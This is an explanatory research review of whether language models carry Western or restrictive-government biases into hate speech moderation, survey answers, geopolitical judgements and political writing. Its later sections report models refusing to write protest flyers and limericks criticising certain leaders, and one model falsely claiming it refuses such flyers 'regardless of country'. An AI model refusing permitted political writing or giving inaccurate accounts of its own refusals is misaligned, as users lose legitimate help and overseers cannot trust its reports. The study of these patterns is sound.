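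Lee and colleagues caution that background information about a country, or different wording, might work better than a bare name.

### A speaker cue worked better for one model than for another

In 2024, Masud and colleagues reused the CREHate posts with a speaker cue for each of the five countries. They compared GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, two of the models Lee and colleagues had tested, with the raters from the country in the cue.

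Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In CREHate, about 45% of posts carry a majority label of hateful. A model that never flags a post agrees with the raters on the other 55%, but its kappa is 0. A model that flags 45% of posts and agrees with the raters on 80% of all posts has a kappa of about 0.6. Masud and colleagues lowered the score in proportion to the number of unusable answers, so a model could not improve its result by declining difficult posts.

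With no country cue, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.52 against the majority labels and FlanT5-XXL had 0.30. With the speaker cue, FlanT5-XXL agreed more with the raters from all five countries. GPT-3.5 still agreed more with American, British and Australian raters than with South African and Singaporean raters. Masud and colleagues suggest that human feedback during GPT-3.5's training may have added to a bias already in its data. That is possible, but the models also differ in size and in almost everything else about their training.

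There are simpler reasons to be careful with the contrast. FlanT5-XXL began with much lower agreement, so it had more room to improve with a better prompt. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on only 500 posts because their requests were limited. With a sample that small, chance alone can move a country's score by several points. This may be why GPT-3.5 agreed slightly more with Singaporeans than with Americans in one study and the other way round in the other.

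The cue also gave the model a different task from the raters'. It stated that a post "was made in Singapore", which was probably untrue for about nine posts in ten, since only 150 of the 1,580 came from Singaporean sources. The Singaporean raters gave their own view of posts from many places, while the model judged what the same words would mean if a Singaporean had written them. Even a perfectly informed model could disagree with the raters simply because it answered the question in its prompt.

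Masud and colleagues recommend adding country and language tags to moderation prompts, because platforms usually have this information and can easily include it. The results for FlanT5-XXL support that advice, but a similar cue had little effect on GPT-4, which is a reason to test each model before adding the tags.

### Do personas reproduce what a group thinks?

The same study tested personas, which is closer to what Piot and colleagues did. The prompt told the model to suppose it was a person of a certain ethnicity, religion, gender, education level or political leaning. GPT-3.5's flag rate was 64% with a Middle Eastern persona and 56% with a white one. FlanT5-XXL's rate was lower with the Middle Eastern persona, at 19%, than with the white one, at 24%.

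Llama 3.1 became more lenient when told that it was from Saudi Arabia. This does not directly contradict the result for the "Middle Eastern" persona, because "Middle Eastern" is not a nationality and the prompts differed. But if all these models had learned the same Western view of people from the region, we would expect their personas to err in the same direction.

These results don't show whether any persona was accurate. Masud and colleagues scored the Middle Eastern persona against the majority view of all raters, not the views of Middle Eastern raters. A persona that perfectly reproduced a minority's views would score lower wherever that minority disagreed with the majority. They explain that few datasets include labels from each demographic group, which makes the proper comparison difficult.

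In CREHate, Lee and colleagues found significant differences by raters' country, race, gender and education, so there are real group differences for a persona to capture. The useful test would check whether a model's personas disagree about the same posts as the groups do, and in the same direction. Matching the overall flag rate would not be enough, since two panels can each flag half the posts but choose different halves.

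### Newer evidence from ordinary tweets

CREHate has a far higher share of hateful posts than any real platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic sample. It drew 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly on one day in September 2022, either at random or in proportion to the attention they received. The samples cover eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Four further samples contain tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where English was the main language on Twitter.

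Three native speakers who knew the local context labelled each tweet. Unlike the CREHate raters, they applied Twitter's hateful conduct policy rather than their own opinions. The lead researcher then reviewed every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful, to keep the labels in line with the policy. This made the labels more consistent, but it probably also removed some of the differences between countries we want to see.

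The team tested GPT-5.1, a much newer model than those above, along with older classifiers. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many harmless ones, and no classifier avoided both kinds of error in any of the eight languages. The older classifiers often misjudged rude tweets that attacked no protected group, or tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it.

Part of the difficulty is that hateful tweets are rare. The English sample had 58 in 30,000. A model that caught all 58 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 300 harmless tweets, five for every hateful one. On CREHate, which is more balanced, the same error rate would wrongly flag nine posts. A model can therefore agree well with local raters on a balanced test and still remove mostly acceptable speech when a platform uses it.

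The wording of the prompt may have made GPT-5.1 even stricter. The prompt told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the human raters' definition referred to incitement to violence and direct attacks. Some of the apparent disagreement between GPT-5.1 and the raters could come from this difference in instructions.

Among the older classifiers, the best available model scored higher on Indian tweets (0.28) and Kenyan ones (0.10) than on American ones (0.07), and lowest on Nigerian ones (0.05). These scores are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest, from 0 to 1.

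India scored highest partly because of how the score is calculated. A model that ranked tweets at random would get a score about equal to the share of tweets that were hateful, and the Indian sample had three times as many hateful tweets as the American one. Even allowing for that, the results don't suggest that these classifiers work best on American speech. Nigeria's score was the lowest, but it is based on only 51 hateful tweets.

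### Weak language skills can look like bias

Language made a clearer difference than country. In the same study, average precision was 0.31 for French and 0.28 for Spanish, but 0.08 for Arabic and 0.02 for Turkish. The Turkish score is especially poor given that hateful tweets were more common in Turkish than in most of the other languages, which should have raised it. But English also scored only 0.11, below Portuguese and German.

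Masud and colleagues had found a similar problem with GPT-3.5. When prompted in Arabic, it gave no usable answer to 222 of 500 Arabic posts, and its kappa was 0.14. In Hindi, 131 answers were unusable and kappa was 0.02, hardly better than guessing. Two smaller models built specifically for Arabic and Hindi did worse, giving unusable answers to most of the posts.

A model that can't give a usable answer in Arabic is showing weak language skill, not a view about Arabs. Weak language skill should cause errors on posts in that language whichever country the prompt names, and the errors should include both missed hate and wrongful flags. A narrative about a country should also affect results in English, and the errors should lean in a predictable direction. By this test, GPT-3.5's trouble with Hindi is a language problem. Llama 3.1's behaviour under personas is not mainly a language problem,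 since it appeared with English posts and translation alone hardly changed the miss rate.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a review of nearly 300 papers, reprints scores for how harmless several older models' own answers were in ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, scored 94 out of 100 in English, 43 in Arabic and 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT, however, scored higher in Chinese (92) and Arabic (91) than in French (86) and German (85). These scores measure what models write, not how they moderate, but they show that models don't always perform better in Western languages.

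A model might also know every word of a post and still miss an attack because it lacks local knowledge. Yong and colleagues point out that in South-East Asia "banana" can be an insult for someone of Asian descent who has taken on Western ways. In-country raters are most likely to notice when a model misses such an insult.

Neglect by platforms is a further cause, and it could harm users in a country even if the models have no bias about that country. In a simulation of AI systems working with human reviewers, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to prevent a similar share of engagement with hate speech. This was partly because the classifiers were worse at ranking hateful Arabic tweets, so people had to read many more tweets. At the staffing levels that Twitter reported in 2023, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively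 unmoderated".

Twitter's older enforcement system also treated Arabic accounts differently. Within five months of the sampled day, it had suspended 27% of the Arabic-language accounts whose sampled tweet was not hateful, compared with 11% of the English-language ones. Spam, rather than heavy-handed policing of Arabic speech, may explain much of the difference. These suspended accounts had often posted scams in other tweets that day, and many were new and had few followers.

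In the researchers' raw figures, Twitter suspended 12% of the users who posted hate in each language, 9 of 75 in Arabic and 7 of 58 in English. Yet the researchers write that Arabic users who posted hate were 12 percentage points less likely to be suspended than English users who did. This gap seems to arise because their statistical model compares hateful users with other users of the same language, and a large number of other Arabic accounts lost access, so it is not good evidence that Twitter was more tolerant of hate in Arabic.

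### Where the labelled posts come from

In-country raters are rare partly because most hate speech datasets were not built around countries. In their earlier survey, Tonneau and colleagues found 75 usable datasets in eight languages. English accounted for 39% of them in 2023, down from 100% in 2016. The researchers then used Twitter profiles and location tags to work out where each post's author lived.

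The researchers could locate the writers of only 8% of the English posts, so the exact share from each country is uncertain. Most of the posts they could locate came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and far fewer came from India, Nigeria and Pakistan than those countries' numbers of English speakers would suggest. Spanish posts came mainly from Chile and Spain. Arabic posts came mainly from Jordan, largely because the biggest Arabic dataset had sought out Jordanian users.

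The word "Paki", for example, is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. A classifier trained mostly on British posts will learn only the British meaning, so it would flag harmless posts by Pakistanis. Any test that used British labels would miss the mistake.

We often don't know who the raters were either. None of the English datasets in the survey gave the origin of both the posts and the raters. Among the Arabic datasets, 63% gave both, and the two matched at least partly. The raters of English data were not always Western. For one well-known collection of English tweets, 48% of the crowdworkers came from Venezuela. A model trained on such labels could learn judgements that are neither American nor local to the people who wrote the posts.

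Research on the safety of language models is similarly skewed towards English. Yong and colleagues counted 118 English-only papers from 2024 at the conferences they reviewed, and 35 that covered any other language. Chinese was the second most studied language overall, with about a tenth as much research as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

### No separate panels for Afghanistan, China or Saudi Arabia

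CREHate has raters from five countries, and Masud and colleagues relied on the same raters for their country comparison. The Twitter study adds India, Nigeria and Kenya. That makes eight countries with their own labels, and only Nigeria is among the twelve that Piot and colleagues selected.

The studies include no panel from Afghanistan or China. Dari and Pashto, Afghanistan's two official languages, are missing from both the eight languages in the Twitter study and the survey of datasets, as is Chinese. The studies therefore can't be used to check a model's verdicts for either country.

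The data for Saudi Arabia are a little better. The Twitter study tried to recruit Arabic-speaking raters from different national backgrounds, so they may have included a Saudi, but the labels are for Arabic as a whole. The survey found that Saudi authors were somewhat over-represented in Arabic hate speech data, and it lists a dataset of Saudi tweets, so researchers would have local posts to start from.

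Some other datasets record personal details about their raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists an Arabic dataset on misogyny and sexism, which is close to the subject of the song remark. The dataset records each rater's gender and religious beliefs, but not their country. The paper also lists PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries, but they rated conversations with chatbots rather than judging whether posts were hateful.

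Nigeria is the only country with both persona results and in-country labels. With a Nigerian persona, Llama 3.1 missed 62% of hateful posts, close to its figure with an American persona. None of the studies above tested the Nigerian persona on the Nigerian tweets and compared its verdicts with the Nigerian raters', although the model and the labels are both publicly available.

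## What earlier evidence shows Western-centric behaviour outside moderation?

When language models answer opinion surveys, their answers are usually closer to those of Americans and Western Europeans than to those of people in most other countries. Researchers first saw this in American models and have since found it in Chinese ones. When the prompt names a country, the answers move closer to those of people there on some topics, such as religion, and become stereotypes on others. Surveys are useful because they cover many places that have no panel of hate speech raters, including China. But they measure opinions, and we can't tell from a model's opinions how it will moderate.

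### How to compare a model with a country

Most of this research takes its human answers from the World Values Survey and from similar surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The World Values Survey is an international project that covers religion, politics, morality and trust. Its seventh wave included 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

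Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 multiple-choice questions from both sources to a model. They read off the probability that the model gave to each option and compared it with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option. For each question they calculated

similarity = 1 − √D, where D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

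Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the share of people who chose it, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all the options. The similarity is 1 if the model and the country match exactly and 0 if they have no answer in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all the questions.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If we assume for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy, then for the United States m is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy, D is 0.21, and the similarity is 1 − √D = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The same steps give 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia.

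On this question the model's answers are closest to those of Americans, but not very close. Americans and Turks score 0.94 with each other by the same formula. A model can therefore be closest to the United States without answering like any actual population.

### Anthropic's model in 2023

Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model that has long since been replaced. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. They thought the likely cause was training text and human feedback that came mostly from English speakers, although the amount of feedback training made little difference. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

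They then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to that country's overall, but some individual answers were much less accurate. For example, the model treated disapproval of sex between unmarried adults as typically Russian, although about 31% of both Russians and Americans said it is morally unacceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When asked how a Russian would reply, it gave that answer 73.9% and gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose.

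A second Russian example is closer to moderation. The question was whether people should be free to make sexually explicit statements in public or the government should be able to stop them. With no country named, the model's answer favoured free speech, with censorship as a last resort, but for a Russian it chose government control. Its stated reasons were that Russia is "an authoritarian regime" with a long history of censorship and that "Russians in general are more tolerant of government restrictions on free speech".

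The explanation's claim about the government is easy to defend, but its claim about what people think doesn't follow from it. People who live under censorship may get used to it, or they may resent it more than people who have never experienced it. The model cited no survey of Russians to show which is true. The same explanation would work for China, Belarus or Saudi Arabia with only the name changed. A model that applies this reasoning in moderation could remove a crude joke from Moscow because it assumes that Russians would want it gone.

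A guess of this kind can still be correct. The model also predicted that a Turk would let the government stop people from calling for violent protest. Its reasons included President Erdoğan's control of the media and a supposed deference to authority among Turks. In the survey, 57% of Turks did give that answer, so checking only the model's final choice would have revealed no problem. When the researchers asked the question in Turkish without naming a country, the model defended free speech instead.

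### Chinese models also answer more like Americans

Chinese models also lean towards American values, so the lean does not come only from American companies. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire about moral priorities and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, though five refused some of the survey questions and were left out of part of the comparison. On the survey questions, the lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Prompting in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese also reduced the lean only slightly.

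Four survey questions contributed most to the gap. Like the Americans, the models found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and false benefit claims harder to justify. The moral questionnaire results need more caution, because even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' answers leaned much further towards the Americans' than the average Chinese answer did.

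In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues that had placed several GPT models on a "cultural map". The map reduces answers to ten survey questions to two coordinates. One runs from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half. This supports the earlier finding, but falling in that half is a much looser criterion than being closest to America.

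The other two models had no position because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1, in the same size that missed so much hate speech with a Saudi persona, did not answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, did not answer the question about national pride. Countries differ a lot on these topics, so the refusals remove some of the most informative answers.

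Such results may also reflect an average view across countries rather than tuning to any one of them. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) interprets DeepSeek-R1's results this way because the model agreed about equally well with each of the six countries it matched best.

### What current models do when the prompt names a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, including China, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. They named the country in the prompt by saying that the user came from there, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, or asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

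| Model | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

*How much closer each wording brought the answers to local opinion, from Wedgwood and colleagues. The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.*

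Even the best wording closed only about a fifth of the distance to local opinion. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because a model that gives one answer can't match a divided population. But when GPT-5.4 was predicting, its answers moved by an average of 0.26 and ended up only 0.07 closer to local opinion, so much of that movement didn't help.

The improvement was greatest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy, where GPT-5.4 underestimated Chinese respondents' trust in their institutions and overestimated Indians' trust in theirs. The models seem to reproduce the contrasts that outsiders notice about a country more accurately than how its people see their own government. The 2023 model's guess about Russians and censorship also concerned people's views of their own government.

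Piot and colleagues used only personas in their experiment. For GPT-5.4, using a persona brought less than half the improvement that asking for a prediction did. If Llama 3.1 behaves similarly, its answers under the Saudi persona in that experiment may understate what it knows about Saudi opinion.

Naming a country in the prompt does not always produce exaggerated answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models' answers usually did not move far enough towards the position of the country they were meant to represent, and they varied much less than people's answers do. Large exaggerations, like the Russian answer about unmarried sex, may therefore be typical only of topics on which the country has a strong reputation.

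### Moral judgements and personal advice

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the moral views of people in different countries, rather than whether the models' own answers reflect those views. For older models, it compared the probabilities they assigned to an act being "always justifiable" or "never justifiable" in a given country. It asked chat models that don't reveal probabilities for a rating instead. It then correlated the results with survey answers. On the World Values Survey questions, the correlations ranged from −0.41 for a small Qwen model to 0.54 for GPT-3.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.50.

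The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers pooled all the topics and countries. A model can score fairly well just by rating theft as worse than divorce, as people everywhere do. Mohammadi and colleagues also entered missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes a country look stricter if many of its people declined to answer. Their breakdown by topic is more useful for moderation, which often involves posts about violence. The models' errors were largest on political violence, suicide and theft, and also large on wife-beating.

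Two other studies looked at advice, which is less artificial than a questionnaire. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 answers by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to personal dilemmas, such as those about marriage, in ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the values reported in local surveys, and the gap in Nigeria was more than twice the average. Japan was the one exception. The advice there was more collectivist than today's Japanese values, apparently because the models had learned a traditional image of the country. The advice in this study therefore seems "Western" in both senses, reflecting a Western standard in most countries and an outsider's picture of Japan.

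In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between pieces of advice that reflected the norms of different cultures, and they preferred the Nordic and Germanic advice. They chose options from the English-speaking group only 11.3% of the time on average, so their Western preference was not specifically American.

### "Good" and "bad" countries

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 109 historical events, such as the Opium Wars and the Korean War, about which two of four powers (the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union) had conflicting views. For each event, a model read a neutral description and a statement of each side's position. It then chose which position was correct, or said that both were equally correct or both wrong. The statements had no country labels at first. The researchers then added labels, and later swapped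 them so that each position was attributed to the other country.

| Model | American view, no labels | American view, correct labels | "Both wrong", swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 71% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 24% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 38% | 76% |

*Answers about disputes between the United States and China, from Salnikov and colleagues.*

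GPT-4o-mini chose the American view in 81% of its answers about disputes with China and the Chinese view in 19%. GigaChat, a Russian model, also favoured the American side. Qwen and Llama 4 were much more even and often called both sides equally correct. An instruction to be unbiased changed little.

Salnikov and colleagues conclude that the models have an explicit bias towards the United States. But GigaChat's preference for the American view almost disappeared once labels showed which view was American, which a simple pro-American bias would not easily explain. Swapping the labels made three of the four models reject both positions far more often, so they had evidently detected that the labels didn't match the positions.

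The statements themselves may explain part of the preference. Language models drafted some of them, and the researchers then edited the text. In the published example, on the Greek Civil War, the American statement names the Truman Doctrine, while the Soviet one refers vaguely to "certain Western powers". A model that favours concrete accounts would choose the American one regardless of any bias for or against either country.

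The sample is also small. Only 14 of the events concern the United States and China, and each model answered three times per event, so 81% means 34 of 42 answers. The models also didn't treat China as the "bad" country throughout. In China's disputes with the Soviet Union, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese view in 52% of cases and the Soviet view in 34%.

The researchers repeated the test in Russian, French and Chinese and describe the differences as marginal, but their tables show larger changes for the disputes between America and China. When the prompts were in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American view fell from 79% to 57%, while that of Qwen, a Chinese model, rose from 29% to 50%. Each change amounts to only three of the 14 events, so these results are weak evidence either way on whether the prompt's language matters.

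Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot did have a clear effect. All four then chose the Chinese view of the disputes with the United States at least 93% of the time. The two models that had strongly favoured the American view adopted the role as readily as the others. This is a further reason not to treat a model's behaviour under a persona as evidence of its own view of a country.

### Can a change of format matter more than culture?

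Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that much of this evidence reflects the questionnaire's design rather than the model. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and changed only trivial details, such as whether the options started with "very important" or "not at all important", and whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the typical spread between countries. A ranking of countries based on a single format is therefore unreliable.

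Khan and colleagues also retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original experiment had made the model choose between two countries. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. This is strong evidence against the claim that the model holds a fixed ranking of nationalities. But moderation often has no neutral option. Piot and colleagues accepted only True or False, and a platform has to keep a post up or take it down. A preference that appears only under a forced choice could still affect those decisions.

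Khan and colleagues also found that asking the models for reasons before a rating changed which job applications they preferred. Many moderation systems ask for reasons, which could similarly change their verdicts.

The evidence for a general lean towards Western answers is stronger than the evidence for the details. Durmus and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and reached largely the same conclusions. Nguyen and Ahmad addressed the objection directly by averaging each model's position over ten neutral wordings of the prompt, and every model they could place still fell in the self-expression half of the map. The advice studies used other methods and still found a lean towards individualist or northern European norms. Khan and colleagues themselves write that their work doesn't show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

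The models' exact positions on the map are unreliable. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, a change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and random variation was larger than the signal. The signal here is the spread between models, not the spread between countries, so it is small relative to the noise if all the models lean the same way. The 42% figure therefore means that we often can't distinguish one model's values from another's, but it is only weak evidence against the lean they share.

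However, noise does not always cancel out, because friendly and combative tones both pushed the models, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values. A careless choice of wording could therefore make a model look more Western than a neutral prompt would.

### Why survey answers don't predict moderation judgements

When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on hate speech, it agreed with American raters more than with those of any other country. But in *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which compared eight models with six countries on broad cultural dimensions, GPT-4 was close to every country tested except the United States, and closest to Iran. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, and the survey result could be one of the unstable ones that Khan and colleagues warn about. Either way, anyone relying on the survey result would have wrongly expected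 GPT-4's moderation judgements to match American raters least.

Survey answers and moderation decisions might not match, because a survey is about the respondent's own beliefs, while a moderation prompt is about whether another person's words break a rule. A man who thinks homosexuality can never be justified might still recognise an insult to gay people as hateful and want it removed. A model that gives liberal survey answers might decide that the policy doesn't cover the same insult.

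Even if opinions did carry over to moderation, Western ones would not all have the same effect. Acceptance of homosexuality should make a model stricter about homophobic posts, while the strong attachment to free speech that Durmus and colleagues found in their model's default answers should make it more lenient about offensive posts in general. Both attitudes are common in America, and we can't tell from a survey score averaged over hundreds of questions which would matter more for a particular post.

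The score also doesn't measure how bad a post must be before the model calls it hateful. GPT-4 and the Singaporean raters seemed to differ mainly in that threshold, and questions about divorce or trust in government would not reveal it.

None of these studies gave the same models both a survey and a set of posts labelled by raters from several countries. This experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the posts from Lee and colleagues already have labels from five countries. Researchers could check whether the models whose survey answers are most American also agree most with the American raters.

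## Do models instead carry over the speech limits of restrictive governments?

Many models often refuse to criticise the governments that Westerners criticise most, which is the opposite of what a simple lean towards Western opinion would produce. In the experiment behind the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a protest flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince. The speech limits of restrictive countries may therefore be affecting what models write for people elsewhere, although the pattern has exceptions that no single explanation covers. The experiment measured refusals to write, and did not test whether the same models, used as moderators, would remove such a flyer if someone else had posted it.

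### The Oversight Board's experiment

In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in this research.

The Board compared two groups of jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board used Freedom House's scores for free expression as a proxy for enforcement. Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation that rates countries' political rights and internet freedom, rates the first five "not free" and the other five "free".

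Any Western bias in the American organisation's ratings matters little here, because the grouping depends mainly on whether certain laws exist and whether people are punished under them. A bigger problem is that protest is also more dangerous where these laws are enforced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the danger.

The prompts asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two pieces of writing about violence. Each prompt targeted an office, a named leader, an institution or the government in general. The Board sent every prompt five times, in English, from an address in Australia, and collected 13,524 replies. It switched off the hosting companies' extra safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

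### Refusals to write political criticism

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The figure for China was 45%, according to Calvert (2026) in *Chilling Political Dissent*. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction. The plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, probably because there were only ten jurisdictions.

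The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

*Share of requests for flyers and limericks that each model refused, for the eight models whose two rates the Oversight Board gives in its text.*

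An American model refused far more criticism of restrictive governments than either Chinese model did. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so a single company-wide rule is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.2 refused often but almost equally for both groups, so it seems cautious about political material in general.

The results for individual leaders are less tidy than the two groups suggest.

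| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
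| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Refusals out of five requests for a protest flyer against each leader, from the Oversight Board.*

Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Llama 4 Maverick also wrote four of the five against bin Salman. If these two models had carried over the speech laws of restrictive countries in general, their results for Turkey should be closer to their results for Thailand.

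Taiwan, the exception in the other direction, has strong protections for speech but had the fifth highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47.5% and 7.5%. Perhaps these models treat Taiwan as a delicate subject and avoid taking any side on it. That is a simpler explanation than Chinese censorship, which doesn't fit well because Beijing has little reason to object to a flyer against President Lai.

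The models' stated reasons don't establish whether they carry over these governments' speech limits. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it couldn't make protest flyers against any political figure, "regardless of country", which was false, because it had made them against Trump and King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable.

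### Did the models think the user was in danger?

The Board argues that the models extend restrictive laws across borders. For example, it says demonstrators in Brisbane who want to speak out about events in China might get less help with their flyers. This goes somewhat further than the experiment, because the request for a flyer began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction. The protest was therefore in China, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was in Australia.

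A model could reasonably have assumed that the user would hand out the flyer in Beijing and might be arrested. Several refusals mentioned this kind of risk. An easy test would be to repeat the request for a protest in Brisbane. If the refusals disappeared, concern for the user would explain them better than imported censorship.

The limericks are a cleaner test because that prompt didn't mention protest. Nearly all the models that refused anything refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. This is consistent with protecting the user's safety, but also with avoiding helping people organise, which is a central target of Chinese censorship.

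### The opinions point both ways

On the opinion questions, the models declined to answer 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. When they answered, they were more likely to say that the user should support the government in a permissive jurisdiction than in a restrictive one. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest against the government in a restrictive jurisdiction than in a permissive one. Their answers about whether a leader had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups.

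The two results come largely from different models. The gap in support, which looks like a Western narrative, came mostly from Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast. The gap in advice about protest, which looks like foreign censorship, came mostly from Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models.

Whenever Llama 4 Maverick's responses took a position on supporting a restrictive government, they opposed it, nearly always on human rights grounds. Yet its responses also stated that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi or Erdoğan. Simply absorbing Western criticism of these governments would not explain the failure to give reasons for protest, and absorbing their censorship would not explain why the model's responses opposed them so readily.

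The models' written reasoning suggests how the two answers can be consistent. The models mentioned "risk" in 57% of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% of the 145 answers for permissive ones. Protesting in Bangkok or Riyadh is dangerous, so this difference seems to fit the context explanation. However, the question was whether there were good reasons to protest, and a protest can be both justified and dangerous.

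The DeepSeek models' answers need another explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a favourable answer about the Chinese authorities all 60 times it answered, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 84% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, so it evidently does not favour restrictive governments as such.

Grok 4 Fast was favourable to China's authorities in 2% of its answers, but it was favourable about as rarely to those of Chile (2%) and the United States (3%). Its low score for China therefore does not by itself show a Western view of China. Taiwan was the exception, at 49%.

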